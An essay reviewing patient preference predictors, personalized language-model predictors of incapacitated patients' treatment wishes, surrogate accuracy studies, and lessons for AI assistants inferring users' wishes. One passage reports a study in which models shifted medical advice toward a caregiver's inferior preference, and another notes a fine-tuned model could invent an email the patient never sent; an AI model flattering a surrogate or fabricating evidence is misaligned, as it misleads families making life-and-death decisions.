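In other areas of medicine, patients' statements about themselves seem to be more useful for prediction than they were in the Swiss study. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their pain, movement or quality of life after an operation or other medical event. In the studies that checked which inputs mattered, patients' own earlier ratings were generally the best predictors. This is probably because asking about someone's knee before surgery is much like asking about it afterwards,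 whereas a fear of dying alone is only loosely connected with a choice about CPR. A PPP might therefore gain more from a few questions about treatment than from many about personality.

Even with such data, the models in that review performed only poorly to moderately. The usual measure was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best scores reported averaged 78%. Only 24 of the 68 studies checked whether the models' probabilities were right, for example whether about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of improving did improve. Correct probabilities matter more for the bookkeeper's son than overall accuracy. A model could be right for 70% of patients and still give a probability of 90% when it should give 65%, which would lead him to refuse the tube too soon.

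Ferrario (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, describes a technological competition that has grown up since the original proposal, with predictors becoming increasingly personalized.

### What was the model predicting?

Starke's models learned to predict people's answers to a single survey question, and most of those people were poorly informed. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital is very unlikely to live to be discharged. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after the researchers adjusted for social, regional and health differences. A model trained on everybody's answers could therefore predict a patient's survey answer correctly but be wrong about her informed wishes.

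Researchers could train a model only on people who knew the facts, but in a sample of 1,469 that would leave roughly 140. A better method would be to explain the odds to everyone before surveying them. Even then, respondents would mostly be imagining an illness while in good health, since 93.9% of those in one analysis of the survey had no difficulty with daily activities. A model cannot correct a mistake about life with a disability if nearly everyone in its training data makes the same mistake.

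Real decisions cannot confirm the predictions of either a PPP or a relative. As Prince and colleagues also note, patients' changes of mind limit both human and algorithmic predictions. But a daughter who visited her mother last week may have noticed that she had started to talk differently about hospitals. A PPP would reflect that change only if someone entered it.

### The patient's own reasons

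The main philosophical objection would apply even to a very accurate PPP. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that PPPs rely on "naked statistical evidence", meaning facts about a group that nothing connects to the particular patient. Stephen John had earlier raised a related worry about sorting patients into categories.

The phrase comes from debates about legal proof. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people think it would be wrong to make Blue pay on that basis, though they would accept the testimony of a witness who is right 80% of the time and said the bus was Blue's. A common explanation is that the witness would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to another company, whereas Blue's share of the traffic would be the same whoever hit the pedestrian.

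The bookkeeper's remark about machines is like the witness's testimony, because she would probably have said something different in the car if she had wanted doctors to try everything. But the proportion of widows over 75 who refuse feeding tubes would be the same whatever she wanted.

Critics also object that the algorithm leaves out her reasons. If her son refuses the feeding tube because 65% of similar women would, he is acting on a fact she might have found irrelevant, rather than on something that mattered to her, such as her hatred of depending on others. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the view that substituted judgment requires the surrogate to reach the right answer for reasons the patient would have relied on or endorsed. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16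 publications and found a similar complaint, that treating preferences as the product of statistics overlooks people's capacity to form, revise and justify them.

In 2022, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to the objections that a PPP fails to recognize patients' freedom to choose and that it uses evidence patients would not use themselves. They concluded that neither is a reason to reject it. *Meta-surrogate decision making and artificial intelligence* (2022), the editorial that introduced their article, says the proposal raises questions about the means we use to decide for others.

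The reply is persuasive if we distinguish evidence of what someone wants from her reasons for wanting it. When a patient's sister tells a doctor that the patient would refuse a ventilator, the doctor doesn't assume that the patient would refuse because her sister said so. The patient's age and sex can likewise be evidence of her choice without anyone assuming that they are her reasons. Predicting her choice this way is also compatible with her being free to choose differently, just as a forecast that most people will vote for a candidate leaves each of them free to vote against him.

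The bus case also differs because a court that finds the evidence insufficient can decline to hold Blue liable, whereas the doctors have to decide what to do about the tube. If they set the statistics aside, they will rely on a relative's guess, their own opinion or a default, any of which may be less likely to match what the patient wanted. Relatives also generalize about other people, as when a son says that women of his mother's generation never liked to make a fuss.

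*Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (BMJ, 2024) agrees with the critics that respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the right treatment. But it argues that predictors could be worth developing for other reasons, including relief for surrogates. A correct prediction is not the patient's own act, as Broström and Johansson's argument implied. This is also true when her son makes the prediction, so it cannot by itself show that he should ignore the algorithm.

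The objection is much stronger when there is good evidence about the individual. Suppose a PPP is given a man's age and sex but not the fact that he is a Jehovah's Witness. It will probably predict that he would accept a blood transfusion, and it will be wrong about what he cared about most. Group statistics are likely to be least accurate for people with unusual convictions, who also have the most to lose if a doctor treats the prediction as the answer.

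A surrogate can avoid this by starting with the prediction and adjusting it for what he knows. If the bookkeeper's remark doubles the odds of refusal, as in the earlier example, it raises the prediction from 65% to about 79%. He should not count the same evidence twice. If he already thinks she would refuse partly because she is old and widowed, adding his opinion to a prediction based on her age and widowhood will make him too confident.

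### Bias, cost and paternalism

A model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for a minority. Suppose 5% of the people in a survey belong to a minority group and the model is right about only half of them. If it is right about 71.7% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 70.6%, the same as Starke's best result. Developers would have to report accuracy for each group to reveal the problem, and few do so in related work. Balch and colleagues found that only six of their 68 studies mentioned fairness or ways to reduce bias. One of the six counted a model as fair if its performance differed by no more than 20% between demographic groups, which is a large gap to allow when the prediction might decide whether someone receives CPR.

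*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that even an accurate prediction can reflect preferences that came from unjust circumstances. African American patients, for example, may ask for more aggressive treatment partly because they don't trust hospitals to do everything for them. If a predictor learned this pattern, following its predictions would give these patients the treatment they would have asked for, which seems better than overriding their preference. But it would do nothing about the distrust, and the predictor would still predict a preference for aggressive treatment in a patient whose own experience of doctors had been good.

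Supporters in the literature that Refolo and colleagues reviewed say a patient preference predictor (PPP) could save money by avoiding unwanted treatment, but some surrogates fear that hospitals would use one to deny expensive care. A hospital with a limited budget saves money when the model wrongly predicts refusal and loses it when the model wrongly predicts acceptance. The patients can't complain about either mistake, so a bias toward predicting refusal might go unnoticed for years. Publishing the two error rates separately would help prevent this. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* suggests an independent board to oversee how developers build and use a PPP, which would also help.

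Doctors risk being paternalistic if they treat a model's prediction as a verdict. The commentary *AI knows best?* (2023) discusses this and other pitfalls of preference prediction. Refolo and colleagues describe a concern that the technology would give clinicians more power at the expense of families. A son who disagrees with a doctor can ask her to explain her reasoning, but he may find it much harder to dispute a percentage, especially if she can't say how the model produced it.

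### A default that the surrogate can reject

Doctors can keep the family in charge by treating the prediction as a "soft default". The doctor tells the surrogate what the PPP predicts and suggests following the prediction, which becomes the plan unless the surrogate objects. This gives an uncertain surrogate a starting point and still lets a surrogate who knows the patient's wishes insist on them.

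Whether this makes decisions more accurate depends on which surrogates object. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and surrogates 68% of the time. If surrogates object whenever they disagree with the model, the final decisions will be the same as without it, and right 68% of the time. If nobody objects, they will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose half of the surrogates are confident and right 76% of the time, while the other half are unsure and right 60% of the time. If only the confident ones object, accuracy rises to 73%, the average of 76% and 70%, which is better than the model or the surrogates alone.

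A soft default therefore works only if surrogates' confidence is justified. The Swiss partners who said they knew each other's treatment wishes very well scored higher, but many confident people were still wrong. Telling them so may also do harm, because confidence about the patient's wishes seems to protect surrogates from distress. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* warns that a prediction could unsettle a surrogate who felt sure.

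Agreement between the model and a surrogate, however, could be reassuring. If the same model and surrogates make independent errors, and each is equally accurate whichever answer the patient would give, they agree 57% of the time and are right in 83% of those cases. When they disagree, the model is right 52% of the time, which gives a doctor little reason to overrule the surrogate. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because both may rely on what most people want. Agreement would then be weaker evidence of what the patient would choose.

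Patients seem to support using a PPP. In a survey of 1,169 people led by Wendler, 78.9% would want one to play a part in decisions if a car accident left them without capacity, and 15.2% would not. Supporters said a PPP could make them more likely to receive the treatment they preferred, or ease the burden on their relatives. Their support depended on the PPP making surrogates' predictions more accurate, which nobody has yet shown in practice.

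Surrogates hold similar views, except about control. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Dana Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people in American cities who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. On the same condition about accuracy, ten supported the idea strongly and eleven moderately. One woman compared the prediction to a road map, and another thought it might reassure surrogates that "you're not alone in this mess". Some favored a PPP for other people but thought they already knew what their own relative wanted.

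According to the paper's summary, the five opponents based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. In the detailed results, only two of them held this view, and another feared that algorithms could discriminate. Almost all of the 26, both supporters and opponents, thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use a PPP.

Howard and colleagues cite research in which most patients preferred the more accurate way of predicting their wishes to the one that was easier on their families. A son who declines to look at a PPP's prediction because he finds it upsetting might therefore be denying his mother something she would have wanted. But other patients give their surrogates a great deal of leeway, so neither requiring surrogates to consult a PPP nor letting them refuse would suit everyone. Howard and colleagues suggest that people could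 use an advance directive to say whether they want a PPP consulted. This would help only those who fill one in, and a PPP is most useful for people who have left no instructions.

### Predicting for children

With children, the aim would be to predict what the patient will want later, since there are no earlier competent wishes to infer. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a 12-year-old called Hannah, whose heart was failing because of chemotherapy for leukemia. She refused a transplant, although her doctors thought she would probably die within months without one. The case is based on a British girl who later changed her mind, had the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

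An accurate prediction of that change might have helped her doctors judge her best interests. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that treatment can alter the preference it is supposed to satisfy, since someone may come to endorse a choice because she has lived with it. The data would also come mostly from people who survived. If Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have asked her at 18 whether she stood by her refusal.

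They think prediction is most promising for children who lack capacity now but will gain it later. They consider it probably inappropriate for children who will never gain capacity, because nobody could check the prediction against a choice made with capacity. An adolescent who already has capacity could use a prediction to reconsider her decision, though adults are generally free to make choices they will regret. Even if Hannah's doctors had correctly predicted that she would later accept the transplant, it would not have followed that they should operate at once. Being allowed to refuse may have given her the freedom to reconsider, and forcing the transplant on her might have hardened her against it.

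## Can a language model given one person's records predict that person's choices?

A PPP would classify the bookkeeper only as a widow over 75 with certain illnesses. But she may have left thirty years of emails, a long medical record and hundreds of messages to her granddaughter. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on such material for each patient, so that relatives and doctors could ask it what the patient would probably want. They call this a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. The colleagues include Rid and Wendler, who had proposed the PPP. The P4 was meant to answer the complaint that group statistics leave out the patient's own reasons.

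Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might indicate that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would want it.

### What a P4 would read and report

Earp and colleagues describe five versions, which draw on:

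1. what the patient wrote, such as emails and social media posts, along with traces of her past choices, such as treatment decisions in her medical record;
2. her answers, while she had capacity, to questions about hypothetical treatments;
3. her choices in experiments that make her trade one value against another, perhaps as a game on her phone;
4. what her relatives and friends say about her, mostly after she has lost capacity;
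5. any of these, added to a model that has already learned from population data, which combines the P4 with a PPP.

The second and third versions require the patient to plan ahead, as a directive does. Only the first and fourth could help someone who never planned, and the fourth brings back the relatives' mistakes.

The proposal relies on fine-tuning. Developers train a general language model further on the patient's text, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output follows the patterns in that text. They can give medical records more influence than shopping history by training on the records more times. The alternative is prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and puts the patient's information in its input. A prompt can keep each statement with its date and recipient, but its length is limited, so someone has to choose what to include.

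A P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain and how strong these preferences are. Her preference about how the decision is made could matter more than her preference about treatment. If the bookkeeper would probably refuse the tube but cared most about leaving the decision to her son, the prediction about the tube would only be advice to him. Where the law gives a relative the authority to decide, Earp and colleagues would let that relative choose what role the P4 plays, unless the patient had already said what role it should have.

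### The tests so far

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They take encouragement from Starke's model, but it was trained on survey answers and was not a language model given one person's records. Most of the other evidence comes from answers to treatment questions, and some of the patients were fictional.

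*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, a 2026 journal article by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. But the 50 patients were synthetic, with answers the researchers generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

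An earlier poster on the same experiment, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), claimed that GPT-4 beat caregivers, who it reported were 50% accurate. The pooled accuracy for relatives is 68%, and the journal article claims only that GPT-4 was comparable to surrogates. The poster also reports a standard deviation of 7.8 points between patients' scores. With 20 questions per patient, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about ten points, so the variation is not evidence that GPT-4 was better at predicting some patients' choices than others'.

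In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a poster from May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 605 synthetic patients choosing between two donor kidneys. GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80.0% after seeing five, so the four extra choices raised its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. We would need its accuracy with no earlier choices, or the accuracy of always picking the kidney that most patients preferred, to measure how much the first choice helped.

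It is unclear whether real patients would be easier or harder to predict than synthetic ones. A statistical model gave each synthetic patient fixed weights for features such as how long the kidney would work well, and generated choices from those weights. Synthetic patients may be easier to predict because they never change their minds after a bereavement or hide their views from their families. However, models of this kind usually add some randomness to each choice, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models twenty examples of a real person's decisions about who should receive an organ barely helped them predict that person's other decisions, although simpler programs trained on the same examples did much better.

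For *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 scenarios about simulated patients and described each patient's values in questionnaires or free text. Language models correctly identified the treatment in question in 44 scenarios and then made a recommendation. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. These scores show that a model can write sensible advice from a description of someone's values, but the study did not test whether it can predict a person's choices, because the simulated patients had not made any.

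*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), by Sim, Foong and colleagues, tested an AI agent with real participants in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to terminal illness with an unresolved family conflict. Participants made their own choice before seeing what the agent recommended for them. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, they agreed with the agent in 86.7% of decisions and mostly objected when it handled family guilt, cost or the odds of recovery badly. The article also reports that the scenario shaped 76% of choices. As with relatives' scores, the 86.7% should be compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer to each scenario, since nearly everyone may accept antibiotics for a treatable infection. Participants could also correct the agent between rounds, which an unconscious patient could not do.

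Thiha and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, which is closer to the situation at the bedside. The model correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices, the surrogates alone 55.0%, and the surrogates with the model's help 61.7%. The smallest number of decisions that fits these percentages is 60, or five per pair, which would mean 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions. If so, the model's lead over the surrogates is probably not luck, though the five answers from each pair are not independent. The surrogates' gain of four correct predictions with the model's help could easily be luck. These surrogates also did worse than relatives usually do, so the model's lead might be smaller in other groups.

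### Why did help from the model add so little?

The surrogates were right four more times, but would have been right 16 more times if they had always followed the model. If they were equally likely to switch to the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, they switched in only a quarter of their disagreements with it (4/16). Someone who wanted only to be accurate, and had learned that a predictor was right four times out of five, would have switched far more often.

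Perhaps they didn't know how accurate the program was, or didn't believe it. A daughter who has known her mother for fifty years has some reason to trust her own judgment over a program's, and relatives are often confident even when they are wrong. They may also have been deciding what was good for the patient, as most of the Indiana surrogates did.

Most people think a surrogate should follow a patient's known wishes, but some would override them. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024) gives more figures from the national survey by Nicholas and colleagues. For a hypothetical patient with a physical impairment whose wishes were unknown, 72% of respondents thought the surrogate should choose life-extending care. That fell to 23% when the patient preferred comfort care. People would probably dismiss a prediction more readily than a stated preference,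 because the prediction may be wrong.

This is a problem for the usual assurance that a human will stay in charge. As with a soft default, the surrogate's final say improves accuracy only if most of the predictions she rejects are wrong, and the overall score doesn't show whether they are. Future experiments should report separately how often surrogates reject right and wrong predictions.

Many patients give their surrogates leeway and want them to use it, which is a reason besides accuracy to leave the decision with a relative. But a patient who gave no leeway would have good reason to object if her son ignored a reliable prediction because he disliked it. Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people say in advance how much weight a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) should have against their relatives' views. A patient could then settle the matter herself, provided she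 knew how often the P4 and her relatives were each likely to be wrong.

The model can also shift its answer toward the surrogate's opinion. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), an October test of recent models, measured how often they changed their advice during a conversation. By the fifth turn, they had changed it in 15.2% of conversations with a neutral caregiver and in 44.7% when the caregiver favored an inferior option. The results were almost the same when the patient was speaking. These models were giving advice, not predicting anyone's wishes, but a P4 built on one of them might have the same weakness. A son who argued with it long enough could get his own opinion back and mistake it for his mother's. A P4 should therefore make its prediction before the surrogate gives an opinion.

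### The critics and their answers

The 2024 proposal drew fifteen responses in the journal that published it, and more elsewhere. Earp and colleagues try to answer all of them in their 2026 paper.

Several critics doubt that the predictions would be stable. Sharadin, who had also objected to the PPP, points out that wording a question differently or more politely can change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test wordings, combine the answers to several of them and train the people who ask, and that framing also affects human judgment. This reply is fair if the P4 reports how much the answers varied as well as the combined result. For example, if six out of ten wordings predict that the bookkeeper would refuse the tube, her son should be told that the other four did not.

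Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worry that a fine-tuned model could revert to the view most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly the patient's text changes the model, and only experiments can show how well that works. Those experiments would have to measure accuracy separately for patients who disagree with the majority, because personalization matters most for them.

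Social media is an obvious source of text, but it may mislead because people post the version of their lives that they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could use interviews and medical records instead, that some people reveal more of themselves online than in person, and that patients also try to make a good impression when they plan their care with a doctor. All of that may be true, but the doctor is at least asking about treatment, whereas it would take many inferences to get from a post about a holiday to a patient's wishes about a feeding tube.

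On privacy, they say that patients have a right to share their data, that developers should respect a refusal to include any source, and that a model run on a local computer doesn't have to send anything to a company. The difficult cases are patients who were never asked. In 2024, Earp and colleagues listed four options for them without choosing one: rely on a relative's consent, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or don't build a P4. A local model could also still reveal things to the bookkeeper's son that she had kept from him.

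Starke and Jox also argue that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons, which requires a relationship with her. Earp and colleagues reply, much as defenders of the PPP did, that a correct report of her wishes is useful even if it comes from someone who cannot explain them. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check, and imagine one citing a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. But a fine-tuned model can produce a convincing email that nobody sent, so the family would have to look for the original.

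In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that relatives' accuracy "seems to hover around chance" and that a P4 would need to be only somewhat better. That standard is too low, because relatives average 68%. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues think a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question them or settle their disputes, and other critics point to the cost of building it. The 2026 reply concedes that the strongest case for a P4 requires a significant gain in accuracy. It adds that a P4 no more accurate than a relative could still work faster, draw on more recent information, ease the burden on families and help patients who have nobody to speak for them. For those patients, it is fair to compare a P4 with a stranger's decision or a cheap PPP.

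How accurate a P4 is also depends on what it should predict. Earp and colleagues now largely agree with Phillips and Wendler that a patient's deeper values should prevail over something like a fear of needles. Yet they propose to test the P4 against patients' stated choices, which reflect such fears. A P4 that correctly followed a patient's deeper values would therefore be marked wrong whenever fear had led the patient to choose otherwise.

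The last objections concern relationships. A relative who disagrees with the P4 may feel that he has to prove his case, or find it hard to resist a prediction that looks like an answer. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, that they may decline to use the P4 unless the patient wanted it, and that a disagreement could help them notice that they are following their own needs. They admit that the disagreement could also cause stress. Results from Thiha's 12 pairs suggest that surrogates have so far had little trouble resisting the model.

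Another long-standing objection is that a correct prediction is not the patient's own act. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using AI predictors to improve best-interests decisions. That use would fit English law and would not require treating the prediction as the patient's choice.

### Retrieving what the patient said

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 is unnecessary if the records include statements that bear on the decision, because the family and doctors should read those statements themselves. If the records include no such statements, the model fills the gap with what people in general tend to say, and becomes a PPP that sounds like the patient. The family often could not tell whether a prediction reflected the patient's own statements or those of people in general,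 because nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output back to particular messages.

She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated this to her family. Recently she told a close friend that she doubted it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view that appears most often. Giving private messages extra weight in training would not help, since Alice expressed both views privately and at around the same time.

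Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would use vector search, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, then finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The family would see Alice's statements for and against life support verbatim, each with its date, context and a link to the original. If the search found nothing relevant, the tool would not make up an answer.

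Her criticism is strongest for patients who left little relevant evidence, since a confident guess in a mother's own style could mislead almost any family. It is weaker when the records contain indirect evidence. The bookkeeper's emails might show that she nursed her husband patiently, disliked people fussing over her and usually did what doctors advised. None of these emails mentions a tube, so a search might miss them all, and none would be decisive alone, but together they could change a prediction considerably. For example, three independent clues that each multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.5 would raise its probability from 40% to about 69%. A good predictor could combine such clues, though nobody has shown that a language model does this well with real records.

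Retrieval also requires interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, the system lists her organ donor registration as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and her remark "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. But many organ donors want doctors to do everything possible while they are alive, and religious people differ about life support. Someone still has to decide what the retrieved evidence means, and surrogates in Ditto's study predicted patients' choices no more accurately after reading their directives. Retrieved messages could at least correct a son's memory of what his mother said and show whether she said it more than once.

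Marchegiani accepts that retrieval is worse for privacy. A search for Alice's views on paralysis could reveal an affair and the private messages of people who never agreed to share them. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

A system could combine the two approaches by retrieving the relevant passages, putting them in a language model's prompt, and showing the family both the prediction and the passages it was based on. The prompt wouldn't have to hold a lifetime of email, and the family could check that the patient wrote the passages. Marchegiani notes that the most impressive simulation of individuals that Earp and colleagues cite, which comes from outside medicine, was also made by putting interviews with those people in the prompt rather than fine-tuning a model on them. To find out what helps, researchers could randomly assign surrogates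 to see the prediction alone, the passages alone, or both, and compare their answers with the patient's.

### Drafts that the patient can correct

A patient who still has capacity can check a prediction better than anyone else. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to approve or edit, and two other critics proposed a similar "P4-Assisted Living Will". Earp and colleagues welcome the idea and expect it to produce more and better directives, but nobody has tested this. Other projects also work with people before they lose capacity. *PreCare* (2025) describes AI assistants meant to help people explore their values and understand their options. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* now presents the P4 as a "patient co-pilot" that learns from a person's responses to scenarios and points out inconsistencies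 between them.

Having the patient correct the draft resolves several objections. She has consented, she can remove anything from her old posts that misrepresents her, and the finished document records her decision. Her corrections would also give developers a record of where the model misjudged a particular person, which they otherwise lack.

She might approve whatever is on the screen. Signing forty answers that a program wrote takes less thought than writing four, and a doctor would later treat all forty as hers. Sim and colleagues' procedure offers some protection because participants had to commit to their own answers before they saw the agent's. A program could require this for the few questions that matter most and draft answers to the rest. It could also keep her original answers and every change she made, so her son could see what she had thought about. If she had changed nothing,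 he would have reason to wonder whether she had read the drafts.

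## What carries over to AI systems that infer what their users want?

AI assistants answer email, book travel or buy things on someone's behalf. Most of their users can say what they want, as can a patient who corrects an AI-drafted directive. But users rarely spell out everything that matters to them, and they may not know a fact that would change their minds. An assistant that acts on what its user would want if she knew that fact has to infer her informed wishes, as a surrogate does for a patient.

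Suppose a woman tells her assistant to book the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding. The cheapest ticket is non-refundable, and the flight lands after the rehearsal dinner. She has forgotten about the dinner, but an invitation in her inbox gives the time. The assistant could book the cheapest flight, book an earlier one for $80 more, or ask her.

### What should the assistant follow?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things that an AI system could follow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws on his work to list six. The table applies these six to the wedding and adds the nearest counterparts in medicine. The medical counterparts are an interpretation and not part of Gabriel's account.

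| What the assistant follows | For the wedding | Nearest counterpart in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what she told it to do | The cheapest ticket | A directive, taken literally |
| Intentions: what she meant | The cheapest ticket that gets her there for the wedding | A directive, read for its purpose |
| Revealed preferences: what her behavior suggests she prefers | A morning flight, if she usually pays more for one | Treatment choices in her medical record |
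| Informed preferences: what she would want if she knew the relevant facts | The earlier flight, if the dinner is worth $80 to her | Substituted judgment |
| Interests: what is good for her | Perhaps the flight that lets her sleep | Best interests |
| Values: what is morally right, by her standards or society's | Perhaps a train, if flying does too much harm | Moral limits on any surrogate's choice |

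Instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences can each mislead an assistant. According to Gabriel, technical researchers largely agree that AI systems should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way, but a clearly expressed intention can also be faulty. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) restates the objections to revealed preferences: people prefer some things that harm them, have preferences about how others behave, and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Adaptation is also a problem in medicine, where it is hard to tell whether a contented patient has new values or has merely got used to less.

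Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but they can still be immoral. Gabriel favors values, meaning principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. Medicine puts the patient's informed wishes first because most treatment decisions mainly affect the patient, but an assistant writes to other people and spends money that may not be only the user's. If the woman wanted to tell her sister, falsely, that the flight had been cancelled, knowing her informed wishes would not settle whether the assistant should write the message. Substituted judgment can therefore guide only part of what an assistant does.

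### How well do models predict individual people?

The most encouraging evidence from outside medicine comes from Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. They reported that the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

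The 85% sounds more personal than it is, because a prediction that ignores the individual also does well on this scale. The current version of the paper, which uses a newer model, gives the figures needed for a comparison:

| Prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
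| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer is 75% as accurate as people's own answers when they are retested (59.3/79.5). Adding the interview closes half of the remaining gap, and adding both the interview and the survey closes two-thirds. This gain from knowing the person disappeared when participants played games for money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the most information had an average error of 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28. This is discouraging for assistants because they spend their users' money more often than they answer surveys for them.

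Other tests of "digital twins", models meant to simulate particular people, found less benefit from personal data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict their answers in 19 new studies. Accuracy, measured by how close each prediction came to the person's answer, was 74.8% with the full data, 74.6% with 14 demographic facts and 73.4% with no personal information. The full data did help the model tell people apart. Predicted and actual answers correlated at about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone, though both correlations are weak.

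Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well without capturing how individuals differ. They split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's difference from that average. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everyone beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The model's predictions accounted for only 2 to 11% of the variation in how people differed from the average.

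People's inconsistency explains some but not most of this. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their differences from the average was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone who is patient about most things might hate layovers. The model recovered about a tenth of these stable, question-specific differences, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%.

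More detail about a person does not necessarily help a system infer what they want. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests that a longer description can make a model's answers more predictable from the description without making them more like the person's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality scores often stayed close to what they would predict for anyone, even when their average error was low. *Selection, Not Salience* (2026), which used people's highlights as evidence of their interests, found a personal pattern in people's choice of documents, but a personalized ranking of sentences did no better than an impersonal one.

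Models can also fail to use the information they have. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the language models barely benefited from seeing twenty examples of a person's choices, and predicted that person's other choices with 51 to 64% accuracy. The simpler programs reached 77% and 82%, so the examples contained enough information for better predictions. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

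These results conflict less than they seem to. Park's interviewees stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In Ahn's data, the model recovered far more about people's support for policies than about their answers to other questions. Models seem to predict individuals best from information closely related to the question. An assistant that has booked thirty flights for a user may therefore be good at choosing her seat but poor at guessing whether she would miss a rehearsal dinner to save $80.

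Developers should compare a personal model's predictions with the choice most users make, just as researchers can compare relatives' predictions with those of a stranger who always gives the most common answer. Ahn and colleagues found six studies that compared a model's predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported a comparison with the average answer. But an average score can hide a benefit. A personal model, like a relative, could be worth having for people with unusual wishes, even if it made slightly more mistakes overall.

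### Do models act on what people tell them?

Relatives sometimes know what a patient wants and choose something else. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether language models change their medical recommendations when a patient states a preference. Basu gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about heart disease, and added statements of what the patient valued, such as quality of life over length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5.

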